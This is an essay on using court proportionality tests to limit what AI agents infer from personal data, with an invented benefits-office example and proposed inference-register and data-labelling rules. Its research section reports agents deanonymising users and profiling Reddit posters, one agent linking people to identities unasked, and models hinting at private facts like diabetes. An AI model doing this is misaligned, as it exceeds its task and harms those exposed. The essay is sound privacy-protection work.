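# Using proportionality review to limit what AI agents may infer from personal data

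## What proportionality review is, and what it would mean to apply it to an AI agent

Proportionality review is a method that courts use to decide whether a public authority has limited someone's rights further than it can justify. Judges ask what the measure is for, whether it helps, whether a milder measure would be enough, and whether the gain is worth the harm. The constitutional courts of Germany and Canada use this method, and the European Court of Human Rights uses a version with looser steps. The constitutional scholar Vicki Jackson notes that the German and Canadian courts have particularly influenced other countries. Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, observed that the US Supreme Court often weighs interests against each other but had never developed a comparable test.

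Constitutional rights mainly bind the state, and judges developed proportionality review to assess statutes and police orders. Its questions are still useful to anyone who must decide what an AI agent may infer about people from their data. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and data sources.

The legal scholar Jud Mathews (2017), in *Proportionality Review in Administrative Law*, explains the four questions with a traffic rule. A transport minister bans most heavy trucks from the highways during the day at weekends. Suppose a haulage firm sues. The court first asks whether the ban has a legitimate aim, meaning a purpose this minister may pursue. Few measures fail this test, and the ban passes because a transport ministry is responsible for reducing congestion and accidents. The court then asks whether the ban is suitable.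 This test is also easy to pass, because the ban only has to help reduce congestion, even if another measure would work better.

Necessity is harder to establish. The court looks for a milder measure that would also achieve the purpose, perhaps a ban on only the busiest routes. Whether the ban passes depends a good deal on how far the judges trust the ministry's own view of the alternatives. If it passes, the last step is balancing, which German lawyers call proportionality in the strict sense. The court compares what the public gains with what the truckers lose, and Mathews concedes that judges cannot do this without making value judgments. The order matters because a measure that fails any step is unlawful, even if it would have passed the next.

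### The test in three legal systems

The German version began as a limit on police power. In the late eighteenth century the jurist Günther Heinrich von Berg wrote that police law may restrict a subject's natural freedom "only insofar as its lawful goal requires". The idea had little force until Prussia set up a Supreme Administrative Court in 1875. Mathews recounts an 1886 case in which the police had ordered a landowner to remove a post at the edge of his property because it endangered the public. The court held that they could only require him to light it after dark. That same year it stopped the police from closing a shop whose owner distributed brandy without a licence, because the shop was otherwise legal. A later scholar, Fritz Fleiner, summed up the principle by saying that the police should not shoot at sparrows with cannons.

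Both Prussian cases are about necessity. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later developed the full sequence of steps and applied it to legislation, and the emphasis shifted to balancing. Its *Automated data analysis* (2023) concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link separate databases and search them with software. Hesse had bought its platform from Palantir and used it in around 14,000 cases a year. The court accepted the laws' aim, which was to find signs of serious crime that might otherwise stay hidden in police files. It accepted suitability and necessity in two sentences. Nearly all the rest of the reasoning is about balancing, and the contested provisions failed at that step because they lacked a sufficient threshold for interference, meaning the facts that must exist before the police may use such a tool.

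Canada's test comes from section 1 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of its constitution, which requires any limit on a right to be reasonable, based in law, and "demonstrably justified" by the state in a free democracy. The Supreme Court of Canada turned this requirement into a series of steps in *R. v. Oakes* (1986), which struck down a legal presumption that anyone caught with illegal drugs meant to traffic in them. According to the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, the limit's objective must be "pressing and substantial". The limit must be rationally connected to that objective (suitability) and must impair the right no more than is reasonably necessary (minimal impairment, the Canadian name for necessity). Finally, its good effects must outweigh its bad ones.

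On paper this test is close to the German list, but a Canadian government that loses has usually lost before the final balancing step. By the department's count, only one law has ever passed every earlier step in the Supreme Court and then failed at that one, in *R. v. K.R.J.* (2016). Someone borrowing the method for an AI agent should therefore answer all four questions in writing, since courts may differ on whether the same weakness is a matter of necessity or of balance.

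The European Convention on Human Rights is structured differently. Article 8 protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and its second paragraph lets a public authority interfere only if it meets three conditions. The *Guide on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), prepared by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights and not binding on the judges, discusses the conditions in order.

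The interference must have a basis in law, and that law must be accessible and clear enough for people to foresee how the authorities will use it. If the law fails this test, the state loses and the court need not consider the other requirements. This happened in *Vukota-Bojić v. Switzerland* (2016), where an insurance company had put a woman under surveillance after an accident and the Swiss provisions were too imprecise to support it. The interference must also serve an aim on a closed list, a requirement the court usually deals with briefly. The list includes national security, the prevention of crime and the economic well-being of the country.

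The third condition is that the interference be "necessary in a democratic society". The Strasbourg court takes this to require a pressing social need, relevant and sufficient reasons from the state, and a measure proportionate to its aim. A measure that is merely "useful" or "desirable" does not qualify. The court thus tends to assess suitability, necessity and balancing together. It also leaves national authorities some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, because they make the first assessment. This margin is narrower where an important part of someone's identity or existence is at stake and wider where European states disagree about a moral question.

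Canadian law is the clearest on who bears the burden of proof. Once a claimant has established that a measure limits a Charter right, the burden shifts to whoever wants to justify the limit, normally the government. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the standard is the ordinary civil one, the balance of probabilities, and courts generally expect cogent evidence. The headnote to *Oakes* uses the phrase "a very high degree of probability", which sounds stricter, but the two are consistent if one reads the judgment as applying the civil standard rigorously. At the European Court of Human Rights, applicants must show that their complaint falls within Article 8, and the government must then show both the legitimate aim and the pressing social need.

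The position in Germany is less clear-cut. People who bring a constitutional complaint must first demonstrate that a violation is possible. In the police-data case, the complainants had not done so for several issues, including procedural safeguards and purpose limitation, so the Federal Constitutional Court refused to examine them. Purpose limitation is the rule that data collected for one purpose may be used for another only with a new justification. The court relied on the government of Hesse's account of growing streams of police data when it considered the need for the software. German judges tend to defer to the legislature's forecasts where the facts are uncertain. In return, according to the book chapter *Due Post-legislative Process?*, they expect lawmakers to monitor what a statute does and correct it. In a pandemic decision, the Federal Constitutional Court (2022) similarly found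 that the legislature had taken the necessary institutional steps by assigning a public health institute to collect and evaluate the evidence.

The Canadian and Strasbourg arrangement is the better one to copy for AI agents. Mathews mentions that some courts make the challenger show that a milder alternative exists. That is hard for a haulage firm and nearly impossible for a person who does not know that a program has drawn a conclusion about them. The organisation that wants the conclusion knows its own data, its costs and the options it rejected.

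### When software draws the conclusion

The most important feature of agents here is that they choose their own steps. *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025), an issue brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of a business that asks an agent to project six months of sales. The agent may decide that it needs two years of past figures, fetch them, find errors in them and turn to other documents, though nobody specified these steps. This is convenient for sales figures, but when the task involves personal data, the person who set it may not know in advance which records the agent will read.

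An inference is a statement about a person that an agent derives from data that does not explicitly record it. Berrick describes agents that take screenshots of a user's browser to fill a shopping cart, and points out that intimate details of the user's life could be inferred from the screenshots. Aggregation means combining data from separate sources so that they reveal more together than each does alone. For example, an address, a water meter reading and a holiday photograph each reveal little, but combined they may be enough to guess who sleeps in the house.

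Permission to read a file is different from permission to draw conclusions from it. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) divide an agent's authority into data access, inference rights, tool rights and action rights, and note that ordinary access control governs only data access. A clerk with access to a file can also draw conclusions from it, but clerks were never given separate inference rights because they can read only a limited number of files in a day.

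The Federal Constitutional Court made much the same point about the police. It saw nothing unusual in officers combining old information with new to find a lead. But it noted that the principle of purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the linking and could find out only as much as their working hours allowed. Analysis software is meant to remove that limit. The court called this aim legitimate, but said the software brings profiles of people's movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search could produce, conclusions based on mere correlation, and a higher risk that the police will pursue people who have nothing to do with the matter. It therefore treated the analysis as a separate interference (an act that limits a protected right and so needs a justification), in addition to the original collection of the data.

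According to the state, a trained officer still decided what to search for on the Hesse platform. An agent can make that decision too. The court's reasoning then applies more strongly, because there is no longer an officer who might hesitate before opening another file.

### Judging a rule afterwards and setting one in advance

Courts judge proportionality after a measure is already in use. Hesse passed its law in 2018, and the judgment came in February 2023, after thousands of uses a year. By then the judges had a statute to read, a government to question and expert witnesses to hear. Whoever configures an agent has to decide what is proportionate before the first query, usually with no complainant to hear from, and has to express that decision as a rule a program can apply, such as "may read the population register, may not read social media".

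The two jobs are more alike than they look, however. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Hesse police described a practice narrower than the law required. The court still found the law unconstitutional, even though the technology for unlimited analysis was not yet available, because it judged what the provisions permitted. A review of an agent's permissions should likewise assess everything the agent could do with its access, including what it has not done so far. The court also explained how a legislature can make an interference less severe beforehand, by restricting the kinds and amount of data and the methods of analysis. Those restrictions translate fairly directly into software settings.

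According to the European Court of Human Rights guide, a state may adopt a general rule for situations defined in advance, even if it leads to harsh results in some individual cases, and need not always examine each case separately. It may not do so where people could lose their only home, since that normally requires a case-by-case decision. An organisation could similarly give an agent fixed permissions for routine checks, but require a human to decide on the individual facts where the consequences for someone are grave.

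Several writers have already proposed applying the test when systems are designed. When the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Smuha et al. (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, criticised the proposal for not subjecting interferences with fundamental rights to tests of necessity and proportionality. ForHumanity's *BOK Proportionality Study* (2025) recommends that organisations carry out such a study before they deploy an automated system. The most direct forerunner is *Proportionality by design* (Juliussen, 2026), a book chapter on AI systems that process personal data. Juliussen wants developers and users to keep evaluating both the means (how they build and use the system) and the ends, which include the inferences a model makes. He also separates the duties of public authorities from those of private organisations.

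The word "keep" is important there because some of the checking has to happen while the agent runs. A study completed before launch can cover the sources and conclusions that its reviewers anticipated, but an agent that picks its own route may reach others. Menéndez González and Syrrakos (2024), in *Preserving Public Values in The Automated State*, likewise consider monitoring after deployment necessary, because digital tools and their settings change quickly. They also object that a test focused on the individual case can miss harm to whole groups.

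### An invented benefits office

Decisions about who receives public benefits are among the sensitive uses of AI that FRA (2025), the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, singles out. An invented example from that field makes the four questions easier to apply. A benefits office has 100,000 claimants. A partner's income affects how much a claimant should receive, and 1,000 of the claimants live with a partner they have not declared. The office does not know which 1,000. It is considering an AI agent to help find them, and it has four options:

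- A: send every claimant a letter asking them to confirm or correct their household details.
- B: have the agent match the claimants against the population register, which lists who is registered at each address.
- C: do everything in B and add each household's water use, on the theory that two people use more than one.
- D: do everything in C and add whatever the claimants have posted publicly on social media.

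Under option A, the office asks people and the agent has almost nothing to infer. Under B, the agent finds a second adult at an address and has to infer whether that person is a partner, since they could also be a lodger or a brother. C and D aggregate data, and each adds a kind of data that nobody produced with benefit claims in mind. Under B, C and D, the agent also processes the data of the 99,000 claimants who have no undeclared partner.

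The office could leave the choice open, telling the agent to find undeclared partners and giving it access to all the sources. It would then have chosen D without quite noticing, because the agent could go on to the water data and the photographs by itself whenever a match in the register was inconclusive.

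## Deciding which inferences need a justification

An agent investigating one household for the invented benefits office may take dozens of small steps, such as finding an address, comparing two surnames, working out someone's age and guessing that two people are a couple. Nobody could put every step through the four court questions. Courts avoid this problem by first asking whether the state has interfered with a right. If it hasn't, it doesn't have to justify its action. German, Canadian and Strasbourg judges draw this line in different places, but all three courts consider more than how private a piece of data looks by itself.

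### Germany: linking data and creating new knowledge

West Germany planned a census for 1983 that required residents to state, among other things, their religious community, their main source of income and how they travelled to work. Anyone who refused risked a fine. The law also let officials correct the civil registers by comparing them with some of the answers, and pass individual records, without names, to other authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) upheld the questions, subject to extra safeguards, but struck down the comparison with the registers and most of the transfers.

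The court relied on a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide who receives their personal data and how others use it. It feared that people who cannot tell what the authorities know about them might stay away from a demonstration or a citizens' initiative. When the state demands information, the court said, judges must consider its purpose and the other data that officials could link it with, as well as the information itself. Under automatic processing, "it can therefore no longer be assumed that any data is insignificant".

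Nobody can call a record harmless before knowing how it will be used, though some data is still more sensitive than other data. A water meter reading is harmless when a billing department uses it to calculate a charge, but it is more sensitive when someone uses it to work out how many adults live in a flat.

The census case was about information that the state demanded from people, while the Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 case on police software was about data that the police already held. The Hesse platform, hessenDATA, drew automatically on three police databases. One was a case management system for all proceedings, so the platform included data on many people who had given the police no reason to suspect them. It also used telephone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and internal police messages. It had no direct connection to social networks, but officers could add data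 from them in individual cases with a court order.

At the hearing, the Hesse interior ministry said that 2,099 people had access to the platform. The police wanted to avert a danger in 2,000 of the roughly 14,000 cases a year. The other 12,000 were precautionary, and the court found the legal basis for these unconstitutional.

The law covered only data that the police had obtained lawfully, but the court still found two kinds of interference. First, using data beyond the occasion that prompted its collection is an interference that needs its own justification under the rules on purpose limitation. Second, the analysis can create new knowledge, which the court counted as a separate interference because its effects on a person may be worse than those of the original collection. The interference extends to everyone whose data is analyzed, including people about whom the analysis finds nothing.

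The court also said the second ground may not apply if the law restricts the data and methods so tightly that the software reveals no more about someone's life than the authority could realistically have found by hand, only more slowly. Compliance with purpose limitation may then be enough justification. Above that level, the requirements rise with the severity of the interference. An agent's fast lookups and new conclusions therefore need different treatment, even when both start from the same file.

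### Canada: what a piece of data tends to reveal

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter protects people against unreasonable search and seizure. A search takes place only if the state invades a reasonable expectation of privacy. Since *R. v. Plant* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada has said that section 8 protects a "biographical core" of personal information that people in a free society would want to keep from the state. This core includes intimate details of how they live and what they choose. Information about health and sexuality clearly belongs to it, but it is less clear whether a string of digits does.

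In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether police need a judge's permission to request an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. Calgary police were investigating online purchases made with fraudulent credit card data. They asked Moneris, the payment processor, for the IP addresses behind the purchases, and Moneris gave them two without demanding a warrant. The police used a public lookup website to find the internet provider that had issued the addresses, then obtained a court order requiring it to name the subscribers. The Supreme Court had required judicial authorisation for this second step since *R. v. Spencer* (2014). The subscribers were Andrei Bykovets and his father. The police searched both homes, and a court convicted Bykovets of 14 offences. He argued that the police had also needed a judge's permission for their request to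 Moneris.

Five judges agreed with him. Justice Karakatsanis, who wrote for them, began by asking what the police were "really after". The police wanted the digits only for what they could learn from them about a person. She asked what an IP address tends to reveal in combination with other available information, and did not limit the question to the use that the police had in mind.

She argued first that the activity attached to an address can be revealing before anyone knows the user's name. Purchases show habits, and visits to a dating site or a medical forum show much more. The state or a company can also match the address with other activity from the same connection. In a Vermont case, MySpace gave the police records showing that one address had logged into a suspect's account more than 100 times in a week. Finally, the activity may reveal the user's name without any court order, for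 instance when the same address logs into an email account that contains it. The majority weighed these risks against the burden on the police of asking a judge first, which it thought was small. It held that the request was a search and ordered a new trial.

Justice Côté wrote for the four dissenters. She said the evidence showed that an IP address on its own reveals only the user's internet provider, which is hardly more private than someone's electricity consumption. She accepted that courts must consider what an item allows others to infer, but wanted the evidence to support each inference. She noted that the police had not used tracking data from companies such as Google, and that *Spencer* would already have required an order if they had wanted to. She also warned that if the court counted every step toward identifying a suspect, any step in an investigation might engage the right to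 privacy, which would seriously hinder law enforcement. Karakatsanis replied that her own approach only required courts to examine innocuous-looking information together with the privacy interest at stake, and did not protect people from every investigative step.

The dissent makes sense where a judge must approve the move from the first step to the second. Police who hold an IP address must apply for an order before they learn the name. An agent with access to the population register, the water data and social media can combine them without approval unless someone builds in a check, so the majority's question fits it better. Côté's demand for evidence is still useful, because one can imagine almost any record revealing something intimate when combined with others. Whoever assesses an agent should therefore ask what it can infer from the sources and tools it can actually reach.

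One part of the Canadian method does not suit this purpose. To decide whether an expectation of privacy is reasonable, the court weighs the public's interest in being left alone against the government's interest in looking, so some of the balancing happens before anyone has to justify anything. An organisation that copied this could persuade itself that its inferences needed no justification because its aim was good.

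### Strasbourg: keeping a record is enough

The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar request in *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018). Swiss police had noticed that someone at a particular IP address was sharing child abuse images, and Slovenian police asked the internet provider, without a court order, who the subscriber was. The court held that the request interfered with private life because the name tied a person to what they had done online, and so could not be treated as a mere contact detail. Slovenia lost because its law was unclear and gave too little protection against arbitrary use. The case is closer to *Spencer* than to *Bykovets* because the police asked for a name.

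Two older judgments matter more for agents because they deal with storage. In *Amann v. Switzerland* (2000), the authorities had intercepted a call from the Soviet embassy to a businessman and filled in a card about him for a national security index. The court found that creating and storing the card interfered with his private life, whether or not anyone later used the card or the entry was sensitive. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the intelligence service held a file on a man's studies, political activities and criminal record, parts of which were more than fifty years old. One entry concerned another man with the same name. The court held that even public information can belong to private life once authorities systematically collect and store it. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), the court applied the same principle on storage to fingerprints and DNA profiles.

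An agent that writes "probably lives with a partner" in its working notes has created the same kind of record as the card, even if no caseworker ever opens the notes. Under option D, Article 8 would still apply to the benefits office even though the claimants' posts were public.

### What language models can work out

For the European Court of Human Rights, storing a record can be enough to require a justification. The German and Canadian courts also ask what someone could learn by combining data. Experiments can measure this, but there are still rather few of them. *Position* (2025), which argues that the privacy risks of language models go well beyond memorised training data, put research on the indirect inference of personal attributes at 5.8% of published work. Much of that research dealt with older techniques.

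*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of four cooperating agents that collects someone's posts, extracts personal details and reconciles contradictions. Using GPT-4, now an old model, the system produced an average of 86 attributes per user for 250 Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments each. For example, it used one man's comment wondering whether he would fit into a small sports car as a clue to his height.

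Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 attributes. They accepted every attribute that the system had given a confidence score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and these made up about 98% of the total. This is good evidence that the conclusions followed from the posts, but it doesn't show whether the conclusions were true, because nobody asked the users.

Identifying a writer is harder than describing one, and it used to require specialists, as in the cases of the AOL search logs in 2006 and the Netflix film ratings in 2008. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated both with agents. For the Netflix test, the researchers drew 1,000 users from the data, gave the agent a few ratings from one of them, with the dates and many of the scores slightly altered, and asked for the matching record. With eight ratings, the agents and the 2008 method all succeeded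 at least 97% of the time. GPT-5's advantage was largest with only two ratings, when it found the right record in 79.2% of cases, against 56.0% to 60.2% for the old method. Claude 4.5 found it in 53.3% of cases, so it had no advantage over the old method there.

In the AOL test, an agent with web access read 40 search histories, none from people who had searched for their own names, and produced ten identities that the researchers could corroborate. The researchers had picked histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or hobbies, so this one-in-four rate is not an estimate for ordinary users. A third result is more worrying for anyone who deploys an agent with an innocent task. In a benchmark with planted matches, Claude 4.5 linked records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases, although the task did not ask it to identify anyone. A privacy instruction could suppress this linking,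 but the agents then did their actual task less well.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the names and links, and had an agent search the web to identify them. It identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. In another test, they searched about 89,000 accounts for matches to 987 LinkedIn profiles. When they set the system so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the matches, whereas an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

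These people had not tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that average accounts would be harder to identify. In a more difficult test, they split each Reddit user's comments on films into two profiles and tried to match them again. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles shared a single film and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more. More overlap made people far easier to find, which is the risk of aggregation that the German and Canadian courts described.

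The researchers add that their models use the same signals as a skilled human investigator would, but at a much lower cost. The agent that searched the web cost between $1 and $4 per profile. This difference matters for the German exception, which covers analysis that finds only what the authority could realistically have found by hand. An investigator could have identified any one of those forum users in a few hours. But at two hours each, checking the 100,000 claimants of the invented benefits office would take more than a hundred investigators a year, and no office would pay for that. The fair comparison is therefore with the manual work that an organisation would really have done for that many people.

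Agents can also reveal a conclusion without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 950 cases. Five current models received the stored memories of invented users, some of which pointed to a sensitive fact such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages, for example about a hotel booking, and another model tried to guess the fact from only the message and the reply. The researchers subtracted the correct guesses that this other model also made when the sensitive memories were missing.

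When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the private fact in fewer than 1% of cases. The guesser still had it among its top three answers in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases. For example, if a reply asks for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, the hotel can guess that the guest has diabetes.

Two features of the scoring widen this gap. Each model wrote five replies per case, and a single revealing reply counted as a leak. A reply counted as naming the fact only if it contained a word from a fixed list, so a mention of carrying insulin on board counted as a hint. Even so, a check that searches an agent's output for forbidden words would miss many leaks.

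### A rule for the inference register

Together, the rulings and experiments support a workable rule that whoever runs an agent should keep an inference register, which lists the kinds of statement about people that the agent may produce. A kind of statement belongs in the register if it concerns an identifiable person, no source already records it, and it has an effect after the agent infers it. It has such an effect if the agent stores it, if someone could learn it from the agent's output, or if it determines which further data about that person the agent opens.

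The one exception is that a statement stays off the list if it follows with certainty from a single record and serves the purpose for which the organisation collected that record. For example, the benefits office may calculate a claimant's age from their date of birth to apply the right rate. The exception no longer applies if the agent uses that age to judge whether two people are likely to be a couple, because the purpose has changed.

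An entry does not mean approval. It means that someone must answer the four court questions for that kind of statement or forbid it. For the invented office, the rule sorts some typical statements like this:

| What the agent states | On the register? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is 67 | No | Follows from one record, for the same purpose |
| A second adult is registered at the address | No | The population register already records it |
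| The second adult is the claimant's partner | Yes | No source records it |
| The claimant ignored the letter and is probably hiding something | Yes | A guess from silence, possible even under option A |
| Two people use water in this flat | Yes | A new statement from a utility's billing data |
| The man in the holiday photograph is the second adult | Yes | Links one person across two sources |
| The claimant is pregnant | Yes | A by-product of reading the posts, which the agent may store or hint at |

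Looking something up in the population register, as in the second row, can also be an interference, so the office may not use the register freely. But a lookup raises a question of access and purpose rather than of inference. The second adult also has rights here, despite never having claimed a benefit, because the German court counted everyone whose data goes into the analysis.

Option B answers Côté's complaint about police work, which applies even more to an agent that draws conclusions all day. If everything an agent derives from combined data counts, the register will contain everything and help nobody. Under option B, the office lists kinds of statement rather than individual cases, so a single line about the relationship between a claimant and another adult covers all 100,000 claimants. Option C adds a line or two about how many people live in a household and perhaps when they are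 away.

The objection is correct under option D. An agent that reads people's posts may produce dozens of kinds of statement about them, as the 86 attributes per Reddit user suggest, and nobody could list them all beforehand. But this counts against option D more than against the register, because an office that cannot say what its agent might conclude about people cannot justify those conclusions either. The office should remove the agent's access to the source, or at least forbid the agent to keep or pass on any kind of statement not on the list.

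The rule can miss inferences that a language model never writes down, and no list can fix this. Such an inference may still affect a letter or a recommendation. The office can look for these cases using the method of Huang and colleagues. It would give a sample of the agent's letters and notes to a reader who knows nothing else about the claimants, and ask that reader to guess their health, religion or relationships. It would then compare the results with guesses from letters that the agent wrote without the data in question. If the first set of guesses is clearly better, the agent is passing on something that belongs on the register. The sample has to include letters to third parties. For example, a landlord who is asked how many people live in a flat will probably understand why the office is asking, even if the note doesn't mention a partner.

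## Stating the purpose an inference may serve

Each entry in the inference register needs a stated purpose, which must be narrow enough for a program to tell when the agent has gone beyond it. If the invented benefits office wrote "preventing benefit fraud", judges in Germany, Canada or Strasbourg would almost certainly accept that as a legitimate aim. It would still be a poor instruction for an AI agent, because almost anything about a claimant might turn out to matter for fraud.

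### Why courts rarely reject an aim

In Canada, a measure that limits a right must have a "pressing and substantial" aim. The courts have added several conditions, which the Department of Justice Canada summarises. The aim must be the government's real one, and it must belong to the particular measure, which may have a narrower aim than the statute as a whole. It must also be the aim the legislature had when it adopted the measure, though the emphasis may shift over time. Saving money or administrative effort has not usually been enough by itself, but the Supreme Court accepted a "fiscal crisis" in 2004. These conditions apply to governments, while Canadian companies are subject to a separate rule about "appropriate purposes".

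Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the aims that can justify interfering with private life: national security, public safety, the country's economic well-being, the prevention of disorder or crime, the protection of health or morals, and the protection of other people's rights and freedoms. Almost any public programme serves at least one of these aims. An office that only wanted to save money could probably rely on economic well-being before the European Court of Human Rights, but a Canadian court would want a further reason.

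German judges also ask only for a legitimate aim at this step. They are stricter about the data. The purpose for which an authority collected it limits what anyone may later do with it.

It is unsurprising that so few aims fail, since governments seldom legislate for reasons they could not defend in public, and judges are reluctant to tell an elected legislature what it should care about. *L'évaluation des objectifs législatifs en vertu de l'article premier de la Charte* (Bigenwald, 1994) found that this step had almost no direct effect in Canadian cases but mattered tactically, since many rulings seemed to define the objective with the later steps in mind. Friedman and Sangiuliano (2023) note that the step has recently attracted more attention, and discuss *Frank v. Canada* (2019), a case about citizens living abroad who could not vote. Even in that case, the Supreme Court of Canada rejected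 the limit because the government had not shown that it was minimally impairing.

### How the wording decides the later steps

The Supreme Court of Canada warned about how courts word a law's objective in *RJR MacDonald Inc. v. Canada Attorney General* (1995). Parliament had banned tobacco advertising in Canadian media and tobacco logos on other goods, and had required unattributed health warnings on packages. Much of the expert evidence at trial was about how harmful tobacco is. The trial judge called that evidence irrelevant. Justice McLachlin, who delivered the Supreme Court's judgment, defended him because she thought a court that states the objective too broadly may exaggerate its importance and compromise the rest of the analysis.

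She therefore defined the aim of the advertising ban as preventing advertising from persuading people in Canada to use tobacco, which is a narrower aim than protecting Canadians from tobacco. The government estimated that 65% of the Canadian magazine market would still contain tobacco advertisements, because the ban did not cover imported publications. The narrower aim still passed, since even a slight fall in smoking could do a lot for public health.

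However, it changed what the government had to prove next. McLachlin accepted that some advertising, especially lifestyle advertising, probably keeps people smoking. She could not see how a logo on a cigarette lighter would do so, and the ban on logos failed the test of suitability. The complete advertising ban failed the test of necessity because the government had no evidence that a partial ban would work less well. The difference between a complete and a partial ban seems minor compared with all the illness that smoking causes, but it is the main thing to find out if the harm at issue is the number of people whom advertising persuades to smoke. Justice La Forest, who dissented, would have upheld the law, partly because its goal was so important and partly because he thought the court should defer to Parliament on a hard social problem.

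The benefits office faces the same choice of wording. Calling the purpose "preventing fraud" makes the stakes sound high enough to justify using water readings and holiday photographs. It also gives the agent a reason to judge whether people are honest, since fraud requires intent. If the purpose is to pay each claimant the right amount, nobody needs to know why a claimant failed to mention a partner. The inference "ignored the letter and is probably hiding something" doesn't serve that purpose, so the office can forbid it without going through the other three questions.

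The office can keep the broader aim. According to the Department of Justice Canada, it can help to state an overarching objective as well as narrower ones. The office can tell the public that it wants to protect the benefits system, as long as the agent works from the narrower purpose.

### The German rules on reusing data

The Federal Constitutional Court (2016) set out the current German rules on reusing data in a judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office, and repeated them in its 2023 judgment on police software. Under these rules, someone who wants to reuse data first looks at the law that authorised its collection, because that law determines which authority may use the data and for what purpose.

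If the same authority uses the data for the same task and to protect the same legal interests, the use falls within the original purpose. The police do not have to show a new danger or suspicion. They may treat old information as a lead, alone or together with other things they know. The Federal Constitutional Court did not think that this allowed pure speculation, because the task and the protected interests still limit how the police can use the lead.

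Any other use is a change of purpose and needs its own basis in law. If the authority obtained the data by intrusive means, the new use must also pass a test called hypothetical recollection ("recollection" here means collecting again). The court asks whether the constitution would allow the authority to collect the data for the new purpose, using equally intrusive means, if it didn't already have it. Suppose the police tap a drug dealer's phone and hear about a planned bombing and about some undeclared income from cleaning work. They may use the information about the bombing, because they could have tapped the phone to prevent it, but not the information about the income, which wouldn't justify a phone tap.

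The test is more lenient than it sounds. The new purpose must be weighty enough, but the authority does not need as much suspicion as it did for the original collection. Normally, the data need only give a specific basis for further investigation. The Federal Constitutional Court said in 2016 that it was not applying the test strictly. In *Counter-Terrorism Database Act II* (2020), an order on a database shared by the police and the intelligence services, the court applied the same standard to data that passes between them.

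The court made an exception for data from surveillance of private homes and remote searches of computers. Every new use of such data requires an acute danger, or at least a sufficiently identifiable one, in the specific case. This applies even when the same authority uses the data for the same task, so the police may not keep a recording from someone's bedroom as a source of leads.

### A decision rule for provenance labels

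A program can follow most of this procedure if each piece of data has a provenance label, a tag that travels with it and records where it came from, how someone obtained it and for what purpose. To apply the German rules, the label has to name the authority that collected the data, the method, the task and the interest that the collection was meant to protect. Before the agent uses an item, the program would go through these steps:

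1. If the label is missing or incomplete, block the item.
2. If the data comes from surveillance inside a home or a remote search of a computer, block it unless an official has recorded an acute or sufficiently identifiable danger in this case.
3. If the authority, task and protected interest all match the agent's current purpose, allow the item.
4. If any of them differs, block the item unless a law permits the new use.
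5. Block it also if the organisation could not lawfully collect such data for the new purpose by equally intrusive means.
6. If the item has passed steps 4 and 5, allow it only if it gives a specific reason to look further in this case.

Software can easily compare labels. Steps 4 and 5 require legal judgment, but a lawyer can make that judgment once for each combination of source and purpose and enter the answer in a table that the program reads. The agent must not fill in the table itself.

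German courts developed the recollection test for security authorities and intrusive surveillance, so a benefits office that used it for every change of purpose would be going further than the case law. It still sorts the invented office's sources in a sensible way:

| Source | What the label would record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim form | Benefits office, the claimant's own answers, to calculate the benefit | Original purpose |
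| Population register | Registration office, compulsory registration, to record who lives where | New purpose; acceptable if a law permits the match, since the office could ask claimants the same thing |
| Water readings | Water company, meter, to bill the household | New purpose; blocked unless the law would let the office demand readings from every claimant |
| Public posts | No official collection | Nothing to reuse; reading them is a first collection and needs its own legal basis |

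Using the register counts as a new purpose even if the office already has a copy. The Federal Constitutional Court treats one authority's analysis of data collected by another as a change of purpose, wherever the data is now stored.

The water readings show a weakness in the recollection test, which is based on how intrusive the collection was. Reading a meter is hardly intrusive, so a lawyer who considered only the meter reading might approve a use that shows when people are at home. This is one reason the German court requires a separate justification for what the analysis reveals.

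### Why purpose limitation did not restrain the software in Hesse

The Federal Constitutional Court considered labels a practical requirement for purpose limitation. Hesse and Hamburg both required the police by law to label data, but the laws allowed exemptions, which the police used widely. At the hearing in December 2022, everyone who addressed the point agreed that nobody was labelling the data. Labelling was not possible in the case management system.

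That system contained crime reports, memos and accident reports, including data on witnesses and on people who had merely reported something. New entries flowed automatically into the analysis platform. The police did not filter them first, partly because they wanted the newest information, which no other system yet contained. It was therefore unclear whether the police could reliably keep out data obtained through the most serious intrusions. Officials also disagreed about whether the purpose rules covered case management data. Two data protection commissioners had assumed in writing that the rules did not, but at the hearing the Hessian commissioner and the interior ministry both said that they did.

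The other problem would have remained even with labels. Hessian law allowed a change of purpose only if the data provided a specific basis for further investigation (step 6 in the rule above). The judges asked the ministry how it ensured this for a given record. The ministry replied that, from a criminological point of view, any record was possibly relevant to preventing serious crime. It added that nobody in the system was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone the police had documented was by definition involved.

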